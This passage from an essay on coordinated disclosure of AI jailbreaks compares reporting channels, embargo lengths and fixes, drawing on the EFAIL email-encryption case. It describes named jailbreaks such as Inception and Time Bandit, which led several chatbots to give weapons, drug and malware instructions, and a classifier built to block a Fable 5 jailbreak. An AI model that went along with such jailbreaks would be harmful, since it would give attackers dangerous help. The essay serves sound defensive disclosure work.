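The Frontier Model Forum may be the quickest way to reach the companies with the most capable models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But an outside finder can't tell whether the first company they report to has shared anything, and developers outside the Forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Until then, a finder can ask the first developer to share the jailbreak through the Forum and to confirm in writing when it has done so. This would help, but the finder would still need a coordinator.

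Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer a new clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, check finders' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify affected developers under an embargo, and inform governments at the same time. After the embargo it would pay and credit the finder. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred in each model and how long they took to fix, which the public currently has no way of knowing.

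No such body exists, and developers would have to agree to work with it. It would also hold the sort of collection that FLARE-AI avoids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave can reply that CERT/CC already handles unpublished software flaws, and that pressure from regulators and possible lawsuits give developers growing reason to cooperate. The plan still needs work, because identity checks would exclude people who want to remain anonymous, and developers who pay for the rewards might push for lenient grading. Expanding CERT/CC's work on AI might achieve much of the same result sooner.

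CNAS would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would test and rate each jailbreak, meet developers monthly, share information across the government, and authorise public disclosure. Government laboratories could probably examine weapons-related answers more safely than a volunteer or a small nonprofit. But CNAS doesn't explain what would happen if a finder published without authorisation, or why a researcher in another country should accept an American agency's decision.

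The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing a newly discovered software flaw is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", but a dangerous jailbreak might be an exception. After the government's handling of Fable 5, developers also have some reason to doubt that it would share its evidence promptly. CNAS draws the opposite lesson from that episode, arguing that officials improvised because they had no established process. It would be better for the government to receive a copy of serious reports and help with testing than to have the final say on publication.

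The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches for them. The order's full text in the Federal Register doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse might handle a software flaw that someone found with a jailbroken model, but it has no stated role in fixing the model's safeguards. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. American officials may therefore hear about a significant jailbreak reported to Anthropic.

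### Does EU law require a report?

The finder of a jailbreak probably has no legal duty to report it. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, so a researcher who discovers a jailbreak in a test doesn't trigger it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

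Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If criminals used a jailbreak to cause serious harm, the developer might have to report the incident. The finder's message could then become part of the developer's evidence, which is another reason to keep a dated copy. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for EU regulators, so a developer would still have to file its own.

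### Matching the channel to the case

For most cross-model jailbreaks, the best choice today is probably to report to CERT/CC and each known developer at about the same time, without first signing a private bounty's NDA. The developers can start work immediately, and CERT/CC can follow up with vendors that don't answer.

The finder's first message should describe the jailbreak's effect and name the affected products, but leave out the method. A vendor has more reason to agree to fair terms before it has the details. If the danger is urgent, though, the finder shouldn't delay the warning to negotiate credit or payment.

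| The finder's situation | Where to report | What to settle in writing before sending details |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak seems to affect one developer | That developer's open channel | When the finder can publish, and the right to tell other vendors if it turns out to work on their models |
| It is a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 and other models | Anthropic's open programme, CERT/CC and the other developers | A common publication date, and permission to tell each vendor which others are affected |
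| It gives help with biological or chemical weapons | CERT/CC and each developer, with harmful answers redacted | Who may see the full answers, how to send them securely, and when to delete them |
| The finder wants a private bounty | The bounty programme, after asking for changes to its NDA | Exceptions for other vendors and governments, a right to describe the work after a fix, and what happens if the developer rejects the report |
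| The finder has already signed an NDA | The developer that holds it, after legal advice | Consent to tell other vendors, or a promise that the developer will tell them and confirm it |
| The finder wants to stay anonymous | CERT/CC | How to exchange messages, and whether vendors will learn the finder's identity |
| A developer has no channel or doesn't reply | CERT/CC, with a record of earlier attempts | How long to wait before proceeding without that developer |
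| The flaw is in downloadable weights | The model's developer and CERT/CC | Who will warn deployers that the developer can't identify |
| The output includes sexual images of children | The authority that handles such material, after legal advice | Nothing with the developer until then; don't copy or send the images |

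## Notifying the vendors and setting a deadline

After choosing a channel, a finder has to tell vendors what the flaw is and how long they have to fix it. EFAIL's researchers described the flaw months before they set a publication date. They sent their first report in October 2017, and the first publication date mentioned in Enigmail's bug report is in a message that Sebastian Schinzel, one of the researchers, wrote 109 days later.

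### EFAIL's private phase

The researchers reported EFAIL in pieces over several months. The table shows how much notice each recipient had by 14 May 2018, when the embargo broke a day before the planned publication.

| Date | Recipient | Subject | Notice by 14 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2017 | Thunderbird | Gadget attack on S/MIME | 201 days |
| 3 November 2017 | Google | Probably the same attack | 192 days |
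| 23 November 2017 | Enigmail | Gadget attack on OpenPGP | 172 days |
| 24 November 2017 | GnuPG | Gadget attack on OpenPGP | 171 days |
| December 2017 | Germany's CERT and BSI | EFAIL generally | 134 to 164 days |
| January 2018 | NeoPG, an offshoot of GnuPG | Not stated | 103 to 133 days |
| 10 February 2018 | Thunderbird, Apple Mail and others | Direct exfiltration | 93 days |
| 16 February 2018 | GPGTools, which makes GPG Suite | Gadget attack on OpenPGP | 87 days |

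Some companies heard even later. Schneier (2018), in *E-Mail Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, puts the last private notices in March, which would have left those companies between 44 and 74 days. Accounts differ slightly on when vendors were told about direct exfiltration. In *Attacking end-to-end email encryption*, a talk at the 35C3 hacker congress in December 2018, Schinzel dated those notices to "End of 2017, early 2018".

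For the first few months, vendors had no date to work towards. In the bug report that Poddebniak and colleagues opened with Enigmail, Schinzel asked on 4 December to discuss how and when to publish. He and Enigmail's developer, Patrick Brunschwig, agreed to keep quiet for now. The next entry is from 11 February, when Brunschwig asked for news. Schinzel replied that the plan was to publish on 17 April.

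That date would have given vendors only 66 days to fix direct exfiltration. The researchers later moved it to 15 May. Schinzel said in his talk that by May they had postponed publication twice and had decided not to postpone it again.

An embargo has to cover the fixes as well as the reports. Enigmail is open source, so anyone can read changes to its code, and an informative patch description shows attackers where to look. On 6 December Schinzel asked Brunschwig to coordinate what he said publicly about his changes, and Brunschwig offered to mention nothing until Schinzel told him to. He could plausibly explain the changes by pointing to a recent security audit, which had found a similar problem that he was already adding a warning for. A company that changes a hosted AI model has no code to publish, although attackers may notice when a familiar jailbreak stops working.

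### Vendors who missed something

GnuPG's developers had 171 days' notice and were still unprepared. Koch received the notice on 24 November, with a request to keep the advisory confidential until the parties found "a nearby date for coordinated public disclosure". By his account, nobody ever told him the date.

The other accounts put more of the blame on GnuPG. Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that its developers "basically stopped corresponding". TechTarget's *Efail disclosure troubles highlight branded vulnerability issues* reported that Koch first claimed the researchers had never contacted him, then found the November messages in his old email. Schinzel was still annoyed about this in December and showed his audience the original dates.

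These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The researchers did notify GnuPG, and Koch did drop the matter, but neither Green nor Schinzel mentions a message giving GnuPG the April or May date. Researchers should keep a vendor on the notification list and tell it about every change of date even if it says the flaw is somebody else's problem, especially if other vendors depend on its software. Koch might still have done nothing, but he would have known when to expect questions.

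A notice to an organisation can also fail to reach the person who later speaks for it. Robert Hansen of Enigmail and GnuPG said the researchers had not sent him their report. *Efail what a disclosure fail that was* (jericho, 2018) notes that another researcher disputed this, saying Hansen had heard from them in 2017. Hansen got a copy on 11 May, three days before EFAIL became public. Enigmail had received a nearly complete paper in February, so his project knew about the flaw even if he did not. Whoever runs a disclosure should ask each vendor to name the person who will answer questions on publication day, and make sure that person has read the report.

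The researchers' habit of removing other vendors' details from their reports caused confusion early on. *Full Plaintext Leak in PGP*, the report Schinzel sent to Thunderbird, had a section on email programs that ended after describing Thunderbird. A developer asked whether the document had been accidentally cut off at page nine, and Schinzel explained that he had deliberately included only the Thunderbird findings. The three example emails mentioned in the report were also missing, and he had to upload them separately. Thunderbird's developers also had an overlapping report from another member of the team. Brunschwig, who had the same flaw in his own bug tracker, asked whether he should fix it in Enigmail or leave it to Thunderbird.

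A single case number and a list of everyone notified would have helped. The researchers could have included the list without describing each product's weaknesses. A leaker could still have used it to choose which products to attack, but it would also have let the developers of related software talk to each other.

Poddebniak and colleagues wrote in their draft that they had told all affected email vendors, but they admitted on the EFAIL website that they had missed one. The admission is more believable because it is against their own interest. jericho called the claim of responsible disclosure misleading and complained that some vendors apparently had no time to produce a fix. That complaint may be fair for companies told in March, but it is hard to defend for those told in the autumn.

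CERT/CC (2018) listed 21 vendors as affected, with no statement from any of them, and last updated nearly every entry on 14 May. CERT/CC's public records don't show what each vendor was told, and the list doesn't show when they first learned of EFAIL.

Some vendors were happy with how the researchers treated them. TechTarget reported that NeoPG called its experience outstanding, but NeoPG's Marcus Brinkmann later worked with the researchers, so NeoPG may not be a typical vendor.

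### Two jailbreaks that worked on eight services

The closest AI equivalent of EFAIL's notices is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), published on 25 April 2025. One jailbreak, called Inception, worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other, which has no name, worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both could make a service give instructions about weapons, drugs, phishing emails or malicious software.

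Nearly the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought the risk was higher because each one worked on so many services.

| Vendor | Date CERT/CC notified it | Notice before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 days |
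| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 days |
| X, the listed vendor of Grok | 8 April 2025 | 17 days |
| Microsoft, which makes Copilot | None given | Unknown |

CERT/CC didn't explain why Meta and X heard later. It may have had trouble finding the right contact or learned only later that their services were affected. Microsoft has no entry in the vendor list, even though Copilot is among the affected services. CERT/CC may have contacted Microsoft in some other way, but the public record is incomplete, even though CERT/CC has decades of experience and had only eight services to deal with. EFAIL was much harder to coordinate because it affected dozens of products.

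The record of the vendors' responses is even less clear. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But its vendor list includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and CERT/CC says it has received none from the other six vendors.

DeepSeek argued that Inception was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It said the model had made up the internal settings it appeared to reveal, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC therefore recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, but still named it among the affected services in the main text. DeepSeek may have been right that nobody had found a flaw in its architecture, but its argument doesn't show whether the jailbreak still worked.

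CERT/CC's earlier notice about a single vendor, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025, VU#733789), described a jailbreak called Time Bandit. CERT/CC told OpenAI about the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published the notice 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. In it, CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder. But the notice's vendor list also shows no statement from OpenAI. The list therefore seems to leave out replies that reached CERT/CC by other routes, which may also explain the missing statements in the cross-model notice.

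The Time Bandit case involved only one vendor, and CERT/CC reported its fix. But the notice in the cross-model case referred to "various affected vendors", which could mean two companies or seven, so a deployer that used one of the models could not tell whether it was protected. A coordinator should ask every vendor the same few questions, such as whether it reproduced the jailbreak and whether it has changed anything, then publish the answers by name. If a vendor doesn't reply, the coordinator can say so.

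### How long vendors should get

The cross-model notice was close to CERT/CC's usual schedule. CERT/CC tells vendors that it generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact them. It will negotiate the date, and may publish earlier if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. The period starts with that first attempt, so a vendor can't gain time by not replying.

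If CERT/CC had given every vendor a full 45 days, X's period would have ended on 23 May 2025, 78 days after the first five companies were notified. CERT/CC instead published on 25 April, which spared those companies and their users a longer wait but gave X less than 45 days.

The customary 90 days is a compromise and wasn't calculated. It is meant to be long enough for a competent company to write and test a patch, but short enough that the company has to start promptly. Other organisations choose different deadlines, such as the 120 days in VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026.

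CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, an older document, justifies its 45-day deadline on the grounds that it is already difficult for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help.

Schinzel's team gave vendors more than 200 days, and when people complained, he came to agree that this was too long. Vendors still had no reliable fixes after the postponements, and then rushed out patches once EFAIL was public. The first lesson in *Attacking End-to-End Encrypted Emails*, Schinzel's slides for his December talk, was "Stick to a 90 day disclosure deadline". The following year, Juraj Somorovsky presented *Efail attack and its implications*, slides by Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues that summed up the disclosure with "It did not work well" and repeated the advice.

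They understandably waited, because direct exfiltration was so easy that Schinzel expected attacks within about an hour of publication. But the postponements don't seem to have made users much safer, and anyone who had already discovered the attack could use it in the meantime.

This is good evidence against repeated extensions, but weaker evidence for the customary 90 days. The vendors of programs affected by direct exfiltration had 93 days, yet according to the same slides, two widely used programs, Apple Mail and Thunderbird, still had no patch or an inadequate one in May. The vendors may have taken the May deadline less seriously because the researchers had already moved the April one.

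It's also unclear when EFAIL's 90 days should have started. They would have ended on 23 January 2018 if counted from the first report to Thunderbird, on 22 February if counted from the report to GnuPG, and on 11 May if counted from the notices about direct exfiltration. If the researchers had published each attack as its own deadline passed, the S/MIME attack would have come out in January. Attackers would have learned how to use HTML emails to steal decrypted text almost three weeks before vendors were notified in February about direct exfiltration, which was an easier way to do it.

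Someone who reports a jailbreak class will probably face the same problem, because variants tend to turn up while the developer works on a fix. The finder should say in the first message whether a variant gets a new deadline. Usually it should not, since the developer could otherwise postpone publication as long as people kept finding new wordings. A new deadline makes more sense if the later discovery exploits a different weakness and publishing the earlier one would reveal it.

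Developers of hosted models can generally work to a shorter deadline than email vendors could, because users have nothing to install. The deadline only has to allow time for an effective temporary defence, such as a new classifier, and not for retraining the model, which can be slow. CERT/CC's 45 days seems a reasonable starting point. Ninety days would be hard to justify unless the finder was mainly concerned about downloaded weights, and even then the extra time wouldn't help the many deployers whom the developer can't contact privately.

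### The chance of a leak

CERT/CC's leak arithmetic can also give the chance that an embargo fails. If each of *n* parties independently has a probability *p* of leaking, then:

`Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

Suppose that *p* is 2%. With seven parties, the number in CERT/CC's vendor list for the cross-model jailbreaks, the chance is 1 − 0.98^7, or 13%. With 40, a plausible number for EFAIL given that Schneier mentions dozens of companies, the chance is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. The 2% is illustrative and is 20 times the figure in CERT/CC's example.

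The formula is more useful if it includes time. If the 2% applies to a 90-day embargo and a leak is equally likely on any day, the exponent becomes *n* times the embargo's length in days, divided by 90.

| Parties told | 30 days | 90 days | 201 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 13% | 27% |
| 21 | 13% | 35% | 61% |
| 40 | 24% | 55% | 84% |

A 30-day embargo with 21 parties carries the same risk of a leak as a 90-day embargo with seven. A coordinator who wants to include more vendors can therefore offset the added risk by shortening the embargo.

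The independence assumption is doubtful, because two vendors might share a bug tracker or a journalist might approach all of them in the same week. If leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same *p*. But *n* is probably larger than the coordinator thinks. Koch received his second copy of the EFAIL paper from a KMail developer, so more people knew than were on the researchers' own list.

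EFAIL stayed secret for longer than the table would suggest. With 40 parties and 201 days, the chance of keeping the secret is only 16% in the table. Schneier thought that keeping such a secret among so many companies was "close to impossible", and was amazed that it lasted until the day before publication. One case isn't enough to tell whether the researchers were lucky or the assumed 2% is too pessimistic for people who fix security flaws for a living.

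### The chance that someone else finds it

Even if nobody leaks, an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Others can discover a flaw independently, as happened with an attack related to EFAIL. In that attack, a harmless-looking email hides a stolen encrypted message, and the victim's reply sends back the decrypted text. The EFAIL researchers found it, but Schinzel acknowledged in his talk that the security company Cure53 had found the same flaw or a very similar one and published it first.

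AI is making such coincidences more common in ordinary software. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still had a point for flaws found with language models. His projects keep flaws secret for 90 days at most. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gave three reasons for publishing such reports immediately:

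- The flood of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes before the fixes were ready.
- Overworked developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help.
- A public report would let many more people work on the fix.

Clemens Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat gave some evidence in the same discussion, writing that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw to his company within the embargo period. He was replying to a participant who thought people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to share Stanley's doubts.

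Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. Some AI companies promise business customers not to train models on their data. Even when a public service does train on user data, new data takes about six months to reach a model, longer than his embargoes. These are decent answers to the worry about developers pasting in secret reports, but they don't address independent discovery.

Another colleague argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying anyone could find the same flaw with one is like saying anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. Lang's duplicates count against this, since several groups evidently had both. Stanley ended up keeping embargoes but using them only when necessary.

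Governments also still support private reporting. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies had jointly published guidance on how vendors should run a disclosure programme. The same issue described maintainers overwhelmed by the volume of AI-assisted reports.

The evidence is mixed on whether independent finders turn up as quickly for jailbreaks. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which jailbroke Fable 5 within hours, had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. But more than 1,700 hours of work and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of a defence that Anthropic tested in January 2026. CNAS thinks that an automated technique the institute developed in February has made jailbreaks easier to find since then.

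These figures measure how long experts took to find any jailbreak, which is easier than finding a particular one, so they don't show that a second person would find the one under embargo. But the embargo may do little to hinder an attacker who can find an equally good jailbreak in an afternoon. It mainly stops people who couldn't find one themselves, and they presumably far outnumber experts at the level of the British institute.

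Rapid rediscovery is a better argument for a short embargo than for no embargo. It also weakens the case for notifying fewer vendors. If an outsider is likely to find the jailbreak within weeks, excluding a developer to prevent a leak removes only a small part of the risk.

### One date, staged notice or a deadline by severity

Schneier favours announcing the flaw and all the patches at the same time. Attackers are almost certain to use a flaw once it is public, so the period between the announcement and the patch is the most dangerous. A shared date shortens that period for everyone, but vendors that finish early must wait for the slowest or release their fixes without saying what they are for.

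Green preferred to notify vendors in stages. Large commercial vendors would hear first because they have the most users, and the many small open-source projects would hear later. Most users would be protected by the time the secret got out. Green thought EFAIL's researchers had more or less done this, but that it failed for OpenPGP because GnuPG, the obvious next choice after the large vendors, would not act.

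Staged notice makes most sense when one supplier can fix the problem for many others. Slides from OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, describe how the German security company ERNW handled flaws in products built around chips from Airoha. ERNW couldn't easily identify all the manufacturers, so on 25 March it sent Airoha the technical details and a list of products it knew to be vulnerable. After several attempts to communicate, ERNW told Airoha that it would contact some of the manufacturers directly. A finder who relies on one supplier needs a date for contacting manufacturers directly, because otherwise a supplier that doesn't respond can delay the fix for all of them.

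Someone who finds a jailbreak is in ERNW's position with respect to deployers. Telling hundreds of companies on the first day that a hosted model they use can be jailbroken would greatly increase the chance of a leak for little benefit. The model's developer can warn them once it has a defence they need to switch on. Deployers that run their own copies of a model have to protect themselves, so they should hear sooner if anyone can identify them.

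Staging is much less suitable for the developers themselves. If Anthropic and OpenAI hear about a cross-model jailbreak in March and Google hears in April, Google has less time for the same work. Anyone who learns of the jailbreak from the early notices can also use it on Google's model before Google knows about it. Notice can also be unequal under VulnCheck's policy, which lets the company give its own customers details of a flaw before the vendor has a patch. This helps those customers defend themselves, but someone who finds a jailbreak should be wary of doing the same, because a customer could easily use a working jailbreak.

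Some organisations vary the deadline instead. Securin's *Disclosure Policy* bases it on severity, how easily attackers can exploit the flaw, and the effect on users. If attackers are already endangering users, the users' safety comes before the vendor's convenience. This is sensible in principle, but vendors can dispute the severity rating to get more time. The rating may also differ between vendors, because a jailbreak that is critical on a very capable model might be trivial on a weak one. Separate deadlines would then make the method public while at least one developer was still working on a fix.

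| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use for a cross-model jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common date | No vendor's announcement exposes another's users | The slowest vendor can delay everyone | All affected developers |
| Staged notice | Fewer people know the secret at first | Late recipients have less time, or never hear | Deployers that depend on a developer's fix |
| Deadline by severity | Dangerous flaws get attention sooner | Vendors may dispute or disagree on the rating | Choosing the length of the common deadline |

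For most cross-model jailbreaks, the finder or coordinator should notify all the affected developers on the same day and give them all the same publication date in the first message. The most severe rating among the affected models should determine how long the developers have before publication.

Suppose a coordinator notifies five developers on 1 March and gives them 45 days, until 15 April. Three confirm within two days. The coordinator tries other contacts at the remaining two, and one replies that the jailbreak isn't its responsibility. That developer stays on the list and receives the same updates as the others.

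On 20 March a new test shows that a sixth company's model is affected. The company hears that day and has 26 days left before the deadline. It asks for another 45, but it can draw on the other developers' experience, and a classifier could protect most of its users within the original period. If the company can show that it needs another week, the coordinator might move the date to 22 April for everyone. A second extension should be much harder to get. If attackers start using the jailbreak in the meantime, the coordinator should tell all six developers immediately and bring the public warning forward.

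## Fixing the flaw and checking the fix

An embargo gives vendors time on the assumption that they will have a fix by the time it ends. EFAIL's embargo lasted 201 days from the first report. On the day it ended, Thunderbird with Enigmail and Apple Mail with GPG Suite were still vulnerable at their default settings, according to The Intercept's *In Apple Mail, There's No Protecting PGP-Encrypted Messages* (2018).

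The EFAIL researchers expected repairs to come in three stages. Users would change how they read encrypted email, vendors would release patches, and the standards would change in the long term.

### What users could do immediately

The safest precaution was to remove the private keys from the email program and paste each encrypted message into a separate program to decrypt it, so that the email program never had the decrypted text and couldn't leak it. Turning off HTML display was less tedious and closed the main route for leaks, but it left rarer ones open, such as certificate checks. Apple Mail had no setting to turn off HTML.

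On publication day, GPGTools, which makes GPG Suite, suggested the milder step of stopping Apple Mail from loading remote content. Phil Zimmermann, who created PGP, and the founders of Enigmail signed a statement that called EFAIL easy to mitigate this way. Micah Lee, who wrote the Intercept article, showed they were wrong by building an attack that worked with remote content turned off, as long as the victim clicked on something.

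Lee had borrowed the technique from Hanno Böck, a security researcher who had just used it to get past a patch for Enigmail. Lee adapted it to Apple Mail in about ten minutes. A way around one vendor's fix may well work on another vendor's product, so a coordinator should send bypasses, like the original report, to every affected vendor.

### Patches that needed patches

The researchers warned that vendors were mostly releasing hotfixes for particular leaks, and that other leaks might turn up. They soon did.

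| Date in 2018 | Days after publication | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | GPGTools' advice to turn off remote content | Lee got around it |
| 16 May | 2 | Enigmail update | Böck announced a "trivial bypass" the next day |
| 18 May | 4 | Thunderbird 52.8 | Some leaks stayed open until July |
| 21 May | 7 | Second Enigmail update | It stopped Böck's bypass, but he still advised turning off HTML |
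| 1 June | 18 | macOS 10.13.5 | Some related attacks still worked |
| 4 June | 21 | GPG Suite 2018.2 | It seemed to work, but only on macOS High Sierra |
| 3 July | 50 | Thunderbird 52.9 | It closed leaks through replies and another through forms |

Thunderbird's bug tracker helps explain why the patches were so narrow. In the bug report *S/MIME and PGP decryption oracles can be built with HTML emails*, EFAIL researcher Jens Müller traced several leaks to Thunderbird displaying all the parts of an email as one HTML page. The best repair was to give each part its own page, but that depended on fixing a separate old bug that nobody had looked at for years, so the developers blocked the leaks one at a time.

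One of Thunderbird's repairs stopped encrypted text from loading remote content, and a participant suggested closing Müller's report. Müller tried a development version and found that two of his three attacks still worked. One put the attacker's image tag in an unencrypted part of the email, where Thunderbird still allowed remote content. The other leaked text through replies, so a developer proposed making all replies to encrypted messages plain text. The developer admitted that this was not the neatest fix, but time was running out.

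Mozilla (2018) released the first set of fixes in Thunderbird 52.8, including one for HTML forms that sent decrypted text to an attacker. In July, a second advisory from Mozilla (2018) covered forms again because Böck had found that a user could still send the text by pressing Enter in a text field.

Apple's patch also left gaps. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-4227* (2018), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists macOS before 10.13.5 and iOS before 11.4 as leaking S/MIME messages through direct exfiltration. However, Take Control Books (2018), which publishes guides for Mac users, reported that GPGTools' developers tested the new version of Mail and found it still vulnerable to some EFAIL-related attacks.

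The plug-in developers depended on others to patch the underlying flaw, which was in code they didn't own, so they looked for workarounds. In the mailing-list thread *Breaking MIME concatenation* (2018), Enigmail's Patrick Brunschwig proposed adding HTML before the decrypted text to close an attacker's unfinished image tag before the private text began. A developer working on encryption for Apple Mail planned to block all remote content in encrypted messages because he doubted that Apple would repair the faulty part of Mail.

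Partial patches still helped. Danny O'Brien of the EFF told The Intercept that two weeks earlier an attack had needed no click, but now an attacker had to trick the victim into doing more. The EFF came to consider Thunderbird 52.8 with Enigmail 2.0.6 usable if people displayed their email as plain text. It told users of Apple Mail and GPGTools to keep waiting.

Lee compared this with Signal Desktop, a messaging program whose developers learned of a serious flaw on 11 May 2018 and released a fix the same day. Like Enigmail's fix, it was incomplete. When researchers reported a second way to exploit the flaw on 14 May, the developers released another version in less than two hours, and the program updated itself. Signal's developers could correct a mistake much faster because they controlled the whole product, while Enigmail and GPGTools relied mostly on volunteers who had to support decades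 of old message formats. A company that hosts its own AI model is closer to Signal's position.

### One unpatched correspondent

Even a good patch protected a message only if the sender and every recipient had installed it, because an attacker could target any of them.

Suppose that a share *p* of users have installed a working patch, independently of each other. For a message from one sender to *n* recipients:

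`Chance that everyone on a message is patched = p^(n + 1)`

| Share of users with the patch | One recipient | Four recipients | Nine recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

Lee thought most PGP users were probably still vulnerable two weeks after publication, which would put them in the table's top row or below it. Messages within one company were probably safer than the table suggests, because colleagues often use the same software and update it together.

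Someone with a cross-model jailbreak can similarly pick the weakest target. Inception, for example, worked on eight services. If each service independently had a 90% chance of fixing such a jailbreak properly, the chance that all eight did would be 0.9^8, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, an attacker who tried every service would find at least one where the jailbreak still worked.

### Standards that came years later

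The revised S/MIME standard appeared in April 2019, 11 months after EFAIL became public. *S/MIME 4.0 Message Specification* (Schaad, 2019) cites EFAIL and recommends that email programs move as quickly as possible to AES-GCM, an encryption method with a built-in integrity check. Programs should not act on decrypted text until the check is complete. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes both email encryption standards, lists support for this kind of encryption as a requirement in its announcement.

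An integrity check doesn't stop direct exfiltration, because that attack leaves the encrypted message unaltered. The new standard therefore also requires programs to treat each encrypted part of an email as if it came from a different source than the unprotected parts, much as a web browser keeps different sites apart.

A better encryption method is of little use if an attacker can make a program treat a new message as an old one. The researchers had done this to OpenPGP messages to get rid of the MDC, its integrity check. Poddebniak and colleagues suggested a defence in which the program derives a separate key for each method from *k*, the key that encrypts the message's text:

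`k_old = KDF(k, "AES-CBC")`

`k_new = KDF(k, "AES-GCM")`

`KDF` is a function that turns a key and a label into another key. If an attacker disguises a new message as an old one, the program derives the wrong key and produces gibberish. This can't protect messages that people actually encrypted with the old method. S/MIME 4.0 still encourages programs to support some outdated algorithms so that users can read those messages.

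OpenPGP took much longer. In November 2017, Koch estimated that a new encryption mode would need at least three years to spread, but the standard alone did not come out until 31 July 2024, six years and eight months later (IETF, 2024). That December, *RFC9580 preview release* (Justus, 2024) announced the first version of Sequoia's OpenPGP library to support the standard, and that version was only a preview.

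By then the OpenPGP developers had split into two camps. In his 2017 message, Koch had mentioned strong disagreements over the new mode and thought the standard might need to offer two modes. In late 2023 he broke with the IETF's working group and created a rival specification, LibrePGP. *Post-Quantum OpenPGP Arrives* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, GnuPG did not implement the IETF's 2024 standard. The makers of RNP, the OpenPGP library inside Thunderbird, also back LibrePGP, while Proton and Sequoia follow the IETF. Koch's minimum estimate of three years was too low.

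OpenPGP users did not need the new standard to be protected against the gadget attack. In June 2018, GnuPG began treating a missing MDC as a hard failure, and that change probably protected them more than the next six years of standards work did. No reasonable embargo could have waited for the standards, but one could have waited for tested stopgaps, which vendors produced within weeks once the flaw was public.

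### What counts as a fix for a jailbreak

An AI developer has four main ways to respond to a jailbreak, and can combine them.

| Response | How it reaches users | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer moves its hosted service to the new version; people with downloaded weights must install it themselves | It takes time, can change other behaviour, and leaves older versions as they were |
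| Add or retrain a safeguard classifier | The developer switches it on in the hosted service, and users install nothing | It refuses some harmless requests and doesn't cover copies on other people's computers |
| Restrict or close accounts | The affected users lose access immediately | The developer must first notice the misuse, and the attacker may open another account |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses the hosted model at once | Honest users lose it too, and downloaded copies keep working |

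A new classifier is usually the quickest lasting defence, because it is small and the developer can train it without altering the main model. Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer among several, along with access controls, the model's safety training, and monitoring to detect misuse afterwards. An imperfect fix in one layer can therefore still be useful, provided the other layers don't fail in the same way.

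Even a hosted model doesn't always change everywhere at once. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it started with its own services and promised to restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Anyone checking a fix should ask about the cloud platforms too.

### The Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's report on Fable 5, and it is the best public example of a fix with a measured success rate. Anthropic announced it on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls took effect, and reported that it blocked the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

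That is fast compared with EFAIL. How good it is depends on what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

`1 − 0.99^n`

This gives 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic's rate was better than 99%, a request that fails once may well fail every time, and a user who triggers the classifier a hundred times is easy to notice. But a 99% block rate is much more reassuring when combined with monitoring than on its own.

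Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although the company lists debugging and secure coding among the things its classifiers are not meant to block. A block is less annoying than a flat refusal would be, because Fable 5 tells the user about it and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

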